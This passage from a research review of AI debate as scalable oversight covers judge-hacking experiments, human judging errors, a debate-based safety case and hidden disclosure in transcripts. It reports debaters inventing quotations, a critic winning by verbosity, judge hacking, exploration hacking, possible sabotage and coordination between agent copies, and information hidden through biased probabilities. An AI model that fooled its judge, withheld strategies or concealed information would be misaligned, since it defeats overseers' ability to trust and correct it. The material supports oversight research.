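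Slower learning might explain part of the difference. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A baseline trained at the same slower pace would help settle this. But Alice and Bob seem to have mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training, and judge hacking did not take over in the remaining 60%.

Judge hacking also spreads easily to new questions. A model rewarded according to the true answers did much better on the questions it had trained on than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. A few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of damage.

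### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

To test whether a weaker judge needs more debate, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its assessments to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the questions itself. The baseline did worst, debate did better, and debate with a rebuttal from Alice did best. With the rebuttal, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with an ordinary debate. In earlier tests, a rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

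The arguments were less encouraging. With the weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Alice used capital letters in her rebuttals and accused Bob in return. The extra round improved the reward for her first answer but did not make either debater more honest.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she followed the instruction, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught her to ignore it, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level, with or without Bob. When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weaker judge, training did not correct him and the judge became less reliable, but Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as before.

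Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to overcome than a goal that a model has learned and may act to preserve.

### Keeping Bob from winning every debate

Debate did not work without the limit on Bob's words. In early runs, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every question, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, reports that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to anticipate every objection.

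They are less worried about Bob's honesty than one might expect, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. Bob can lie as long as he makes her answers better. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney. This aim is weaker than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both debaters would do best by telling the truth.

The 100-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error, and it doesn't make the judge better at recognising a valid objection. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So Bob can often recognise a wrong solution without being able to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

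### Where other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project by Wells and colleagues with a similar design but a less reassuring result. Alice's solutions also became more accurate in that project, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates where Bob spoke twice, he learned to agree with Alice at first and then attack her in his final statement, when she could no longer reply.

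Accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. A judge who accepts only 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but still rewards Alice more often when she is right than when she is wrong.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the projects mainly to the questions and models. Wells and colleagues used easier questions that their model could already answer well, so they had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder questions and more capable models, and updated all the models' parameters.

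The word limit may matter just as much. In both projects, Bob spoke after Alice and earned reward only by getting her answer rejected. When Kenton and colleagues let him write as much as he liked, he exploited the judge in their experiment too. Both sets of results therefore indicate that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless something prevents it.

A study by Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, raises the question of whether Bob needs any training. They imitated training by generating many texts and selecting the ones that scored best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, more than 52,000 texts in all, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored the debates. The researchers then calculated how accurate Alice would be if she always used the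 highest-scoring of ten solutions, and whether it mattered if Bob chose his critiques the same way.

The experiments used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge scored highly lowered accuracy, but with a critique added, the same selection raised it. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than a random one, made almost no difference to Alice's accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggested that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, and that picking the harshest critique added little.

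Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their early tests, critics that did not train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic, so they consider training Bob essential. Gould and colleagues offer several reasons why selection might miss the benefit. Choosing the best of ten may not optimise Alice strongly enough to expose the weaknesses of an untrained critic, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't produce a trick that works on every question, such as Alice impersonating the judge. Training would give Alice thousands of questions on which to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. This last explanation seems the most plausible, but nobody has tested it by training models on Gould and colleagues' questions.

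### Does a better judge help, or a bigger lead?

If judge hacking is the main danger, a developer needs to know which judges resist it. What matters most may be the judge's lead over the model in training, as in the ratings that Engels and colleagues used to model supervision, or it may be the judge's own quality. In October 2026, Wang tried to separate these two possibilities in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of a small model and a judge, none of which involved debate.

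In one comparison, the first judge had about six times as many parameters as the model and the second had about five times as many, but the second was the better judge. Wang counted a judge as fooled once it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. This took about 26 training steps for the first judge and 90 for the second.

Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Size alone did not reliably predict how much a judge would be fooled. Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters, each from a different developer, ended up accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would have rejected at the start.

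The better judges still made simple mistakes. One accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang's conclusion is cautious because 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the model, the case that interested Kenton and colleagues.

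### What final answers leave out

None of these mathematics experiments directly tests obfuscated arguments. The judge only has to decide whether a final answer is right, so Bob can win by giving a better answer without finding the flaw in Alice's reasoning. In the DeepMind experiment, the normal judge could also solve about two-thirds of the questions without help. Bob could learn to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, so he could probably find many of the errors, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

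Judging by the final answer also loses an advantage of debate. If Bob points out a false step, the judge can't reject the solution on that basis alone, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. The judge may have to solve the whole question instead of deciding a single claim, as in an argument tree. Guan and Hou trained models on a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, but those models barely learned to play it.

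### The human labels behind an automatic judge

Training by debate uses far more verdicts than people could supply. Arnesen and colleagues needed about 20,000 verdicts to train their debaters, which would take a person more than 3,300 hours at ten minutes each. The DeepMind experiment used 80,000 verdicts for every 10,000 debates, and in both experiments all the verdicts came from models.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to continue, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which nobody could read quickly enough. They think people should write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

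People may also have to help train the judge. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were defending the right answer. They corrected this by training it on human verdicts from 851 debates and 760 consultancies, though about 10% of the verdicts may have been wrong. Those 1,611 verdicts were enough for all the training that followed.

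Checking a judge takes further labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. One can then correct the judge's overall acceptance rate:

share of right answers = (acceptance rate − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and b is the share of right answers it accepts. In the example with 100 solutions, the judge at first accepted 75% of them, with a = 33% and b = 93%. The formula gives the correct result of 70%.

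By a rough calculation, estimating a to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 340 wrong solutions. If 30% of solutions are wrong, people have to label about 1,140 to find that many. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections of this kind with as few as 15 human labels, but a sample that small can be very misleading if the developer has also used it to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 cases, but it agreed with them on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

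The estimates of a and b go out of date during training as the model learns to fool the judge. Suppose the acceptance rate in the example rises from 75% to 85% only because the judge has started to accept more wrong solutions. With the old values of a and b, the formula would estimate that 87% of answers are right, and the developer would mistake judge hacking for progress. The developer would therefore need new labels at intervals during training. Ten checks of the size calculated above would require about 11,400 labels. An answer key can provide them for competition mathematics, but an expert could need hours to label a single research plan or large change to a program.

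## When the human judgements are wrong, 2025–2026

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the proofs about debate treat a person's answer about a leaf as correct by definition. People get some leaves wrong, and how much this matters depends largely on whether different people make the same mistakes.

### Mistakes that more votes can remove

A random error is one that another judge would probably not repeat. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 83.7% of the time with five judges, 90.1% with nine, just under 95% with 15, and 96.0% with 17.

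A systematic error is one that people share. Suppose that people are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where most of them have the same misconception. Each judge is right 70% of the time on average. The majority of 17 judges is right on only about 81% of the questions, and adding more judges lowers that figure towards 80%, because a larger group is more likely to get the other fifth wrong.

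*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how shared errors limit a panel. If K judges each have an error rate e, and their errors have an average correlation c, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)c] / K

When the correlation between judges is 0.3, a panel of 17 is only as steady as about three independent judges, and no panel of any size can match four. In the study's tests, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

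Even random errors cause problems if one failed check is enough to reject a claim, as in FBS debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation* gives the example of a person who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If a bad schedule breaks at least 10% of its requirements, the person needs to check 29 requirements at random to have less than a 5% chance of accepting it. If they wrongly see a conflict in 1% of checks, they will also reject about a quarter of the good schedules. This approach requires a known limit on how often the person makes mistakes, and there is no useful limit for a question that nearly everybody gets wrong.

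### Debaters who create or find mistakes

A debater can also push many judges towards the same mistake. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate about a detective story. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one of the models used a rhetorical trick: long arguments, jargon, logical fallacies, or returning to a point from its opening speech to anchor the judge's view. The facts of the story stayed the same.

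The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick. Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

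A shift of this size can make a majority vote less accurate than a single judge, instead of more accurate. If each judge is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 independent judges is right about 84% of the time. If a trick lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority is right only about 23% of the time.

The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to debaters' tricks, but not how often a trained debater would use them. Liu and colleagues told the models which tricks to use, and kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. Only one side used a trick in each debate, so we don't know whether the effects would cancel out if both did.

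Carro and colleagues report an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. When a debate narrows to a single leaf, this risk depends on how badly people judge the worst claims a debater can reach, rather than on how well they judge on average. If people misjudge one leaf in a thousand, they misjudge about 531 leaves in the tree of width 9 and depth 6. A dishonest Alice who can predict these mistakes has an incentive to design her sub-claims so that the debate ends at one of those leaves.

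Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries with diverse members could reduce this risk, but this would help only if the members have different blind spots. Tests by Carro and colleagues give the idea limited support, since larger panels of model judges did no better and the researchers did not test voting in diverse panels. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements, so they could not look for claims that the whole jury would misjudge.

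Debate can strengthen a shared mistake. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the starting belief was true.

### Can debate work if some answers are wrong?

The second protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement between people, but not for questions that most people get wrong. The paper leaves open whether debate could still work if people were wrong about any limited set of questions, or about a set chosen at random.

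Random errors do much less harm than errors in the worst possible places. In the tree of width 9 and depth 6, with six of nine sub-claims in favour at every split, suppose people misjudge a random 1% of the leaves. Majority voting corrects nearly all of these errors, so about 0.14% of the claims one level up come out wrong, and about 0.003% of the claims above those. But if the errors are in the worst possible places, 64 of them are enough to reverse the conclusion, which is only 0.012% of the leaves.

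The single-model spot checks that Chen and colleagues propose partly address this problem, because they already allow for a small fraction of wrong answers. Both human mistakes and the model's false answers count towards that fraction. If a result still holds when 2% of the answers are wrong, and people get 1% wrong, the judge has to detect a model that lies about another 1%, which takes about twice as many checks as detecting one that lies about 2%.

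Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume this kind of robustness, since a result that a few human mistakes could overturn would not mean much. But Guan and colleagues selected the 50 images of handwritten digits in their test so that the computations could tolerate errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They acknowledge that the test does not show that more complex computations are robust.

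### Letting Bob overrule people

Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a proposal for debate itself in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. With ε = 1%, it works like this:

1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
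2. Bob can mark up to 1% of all questions as ones that people would get wrong.
3. If the debate needs a person's answer to a marked question, Bob chooses the answer instead.

If people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, Bob can mark exactly those and supply the right answers, so Alice can't win with a false claim that depends on human mistakes. But Bob may also overrule people who are right. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds no matter which 1% of the answers are wrong.

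In the example tree, suppose all nine sub-claims are in favour at every split. Bob would have to overrule 15,625 leaves (2.9%) to reverse the conclusion, so Alice wins. If six of the nine are in favour, he has to overrule only 64, and Alice loses even though her claim is true.

The calculation takes 1% to mean 1% of the leaves in this tree. If it means 1% of all the questions people normally answer, every question relevant to the debate may fit within Bob's allowance. A reader of the proposal pointed out that Alice would then have little chance of winning. The allowance could instead be 1% of the questions that trained debaters put to people, but the debaters might drift towards strange questions that people get wrong far more than 1% of the time.

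Bob can't list every question he wants to mark, so the proposal replaces the list with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The debaters can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question, and they restore him to the saved state each time so that his answers can't depend on earlier ones. Random test questions show whether he rejects too many. This resembles cross-examination, but Cliff has to work out in advance where people are likely to be wrong, which could be very hard. It is also unclear what happens if the debaters have limited computation.

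Choosing ε is difficult too, because many of the questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion was to have larger teams of experts re-examine a sample. Another was to raise ε until the method stops being useful, then lower it a little. The second approach finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate, but doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

### A safety case based on debate

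A developer who wants to rely on debate has to show that human error is low enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what such an argument would need. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers. They judged that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available. Evidence since then has strengthened some of its premises more than others.

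The setting limits the agent to working in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent then sends out a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The questions exclude value judgements, partly because the researchers expect less human bias on technical questions.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that expectation for AI alignment research. Training pressure shifts an agent's mistakes towards those that reviewers are least likely to notice, and models that share data and weights may make the same mistakes. The paper's forum version adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

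The next premise is that the debate protocol rewards correct answers. Obfuscated arguments would prevent this. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal process that expands every argument and counterargument and has a person judge every leaf. The debate must give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process must nearly always be right.

Theory now supports the first of these requirements much better than in 2025, when prover–estimator debate was still unpublished. The corrected proof for prover–estimator debate and the protocol by Li and colleagues both cover arguments that a few errors can't overturn. But nobody knows how many research questions have such arguments, and models learned little in the one attempt to train them on prover–estimator debate.

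The ideal process could also be wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, but consider systematic errors among the hardest parts of the case. The detective experiment suggests this concern is justified. A dishonest debater could also exploit ambiguous words, as in the iceberg debate, and a person who sees only one leaf would not notice. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover–estimator debate does not prevent this, and hope to combine the method with cross-examination.

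Training must also reach a state in which neither debater could do much better with a different strategy. A developer can see when a model stops improving, but not whether it has missed a better strategy. A model might avoid certain strategies on purpose so that training cannot reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never raise a particular objection, to keep people from learning about it.

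Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against this a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob. If her reward then falls sharply, the original training had missed something. In Google DeepMind's experiment, training overcame an instruction to give wrong answers, but that result is weak evidence about a model that hides a strategy on purpose.

The fourth premise is that rare errors are tolerable. Suppose a bad decision costs at most D, the developer retrains the agent after every k decisions, and a share ε of its decisions are still wrong after training. Ignoring constants, the total loss over T decisions is at most

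D × (k√T + εT)

For k = 10 and ε = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. After that, most of the possible loss comes from errors that remain after training.

To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. Sabotage must therefore require more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 1% are bad at random, it will almost never take 30 bad ones in the same run. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth also averages 1%. Resetting the data centre removes the agent's memory of other runs, but copies of the same model might still follow the same plan without communicating.

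The developer also debates the finished paper n times and uses it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing all five when n is 5. If a blind spot in the judge affects every debate equally, the chance is still 10%.

We also don't know whether debate can make ε small enough. In the DeepMind experiment, even at its peak accuracy, the model answered about a quarter of new mathematics questions wrong. Many of these were probably honest mistakes, but the safety case counts every wrong answer.

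Finally, the agent must stay honest while the company uses it. A model might behave well only because it knows it is in training, so the safety case continues training throughout the agent's use, with a debate about every answer and action. This keeps the agent's incentives the same but gives it more time to learn the judge's weaknesses. DeepMind found that debate keeps a judge reliable for longer, but tested this on only one kind of task. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails for uses in which one error could be disastrous, because retraining afterwards would come too late.

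### What honest debaters can still choose

Even if every verdict is right and every statement is true, Alice can still choose which true things to say. In an example from Holland and colleagues, Alice debates whether a bridge is unsafe, but she may also want people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only evidence that points to poor maintenance. The judge decides only whether the bridge is unsafe, so the debate doesn't test the impression she gives about the cause.

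They study this mathematically in the version of doubly-efficient debate where people's answers vary and Alice states a probability at each step. Suppose she also wants to reveal a hidden fact with two possible values, such as whether poor maintenance caused the damage. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if poor maintenance was the cause, and subtracts Δ if it was not.

If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is the precision setting in the original proof, an honest Bob has no good grounds to object. With the original constants and K = 1, this limit is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 points of the chance that the instructions themselves end in a yes. But the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

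Δ² × T

until the transcript reveals about as much as there is to know. T is the number of steps. The square appears for the same reason that a coin with half the bias takes four times as many tosses to detect. At the limit of 1/2,400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. A larger Δ would reveal the fact sooner but give Bob more chance to catch her, so Alice has to trade disclosure against winning.

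The proposed remedy lets Bob object to a pattern as well as a single step. He can claim that Alice's probabilities over the last W steps were biased in one direction on average. Holland and colleagues prove that if Alice doesn't shift her probabilities, she still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true. If she shifts them by 1/(d√W) or more, she wins at most one time in 150.

With a window of 10,000 steps, this catches shifts of 1/15,000. To keep her shifts below that, Alice would need about 225 million steps for Δ²T to reach 1. But to settle Bob's objection, the judge needs human answers about the whole window of steps instead of one step, which loses much of the saving debate was meant to provide.

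The remedy also works only against a consistent bias in one direction, and Holland and colleagues do not claim that it keeps a transcript free of hidden information. Alice might still hide information by using a less regular pattern or by choosing between several equally correct answers. Their measure covers what a transcript reveals, not whether anyone notices or is harmed. The hidden fact about the bridge, for example, could be true and useful. The danger is greater if later copies of the agent can read the transcripts, because the safety case depends on separate runs being unable to coordinate.
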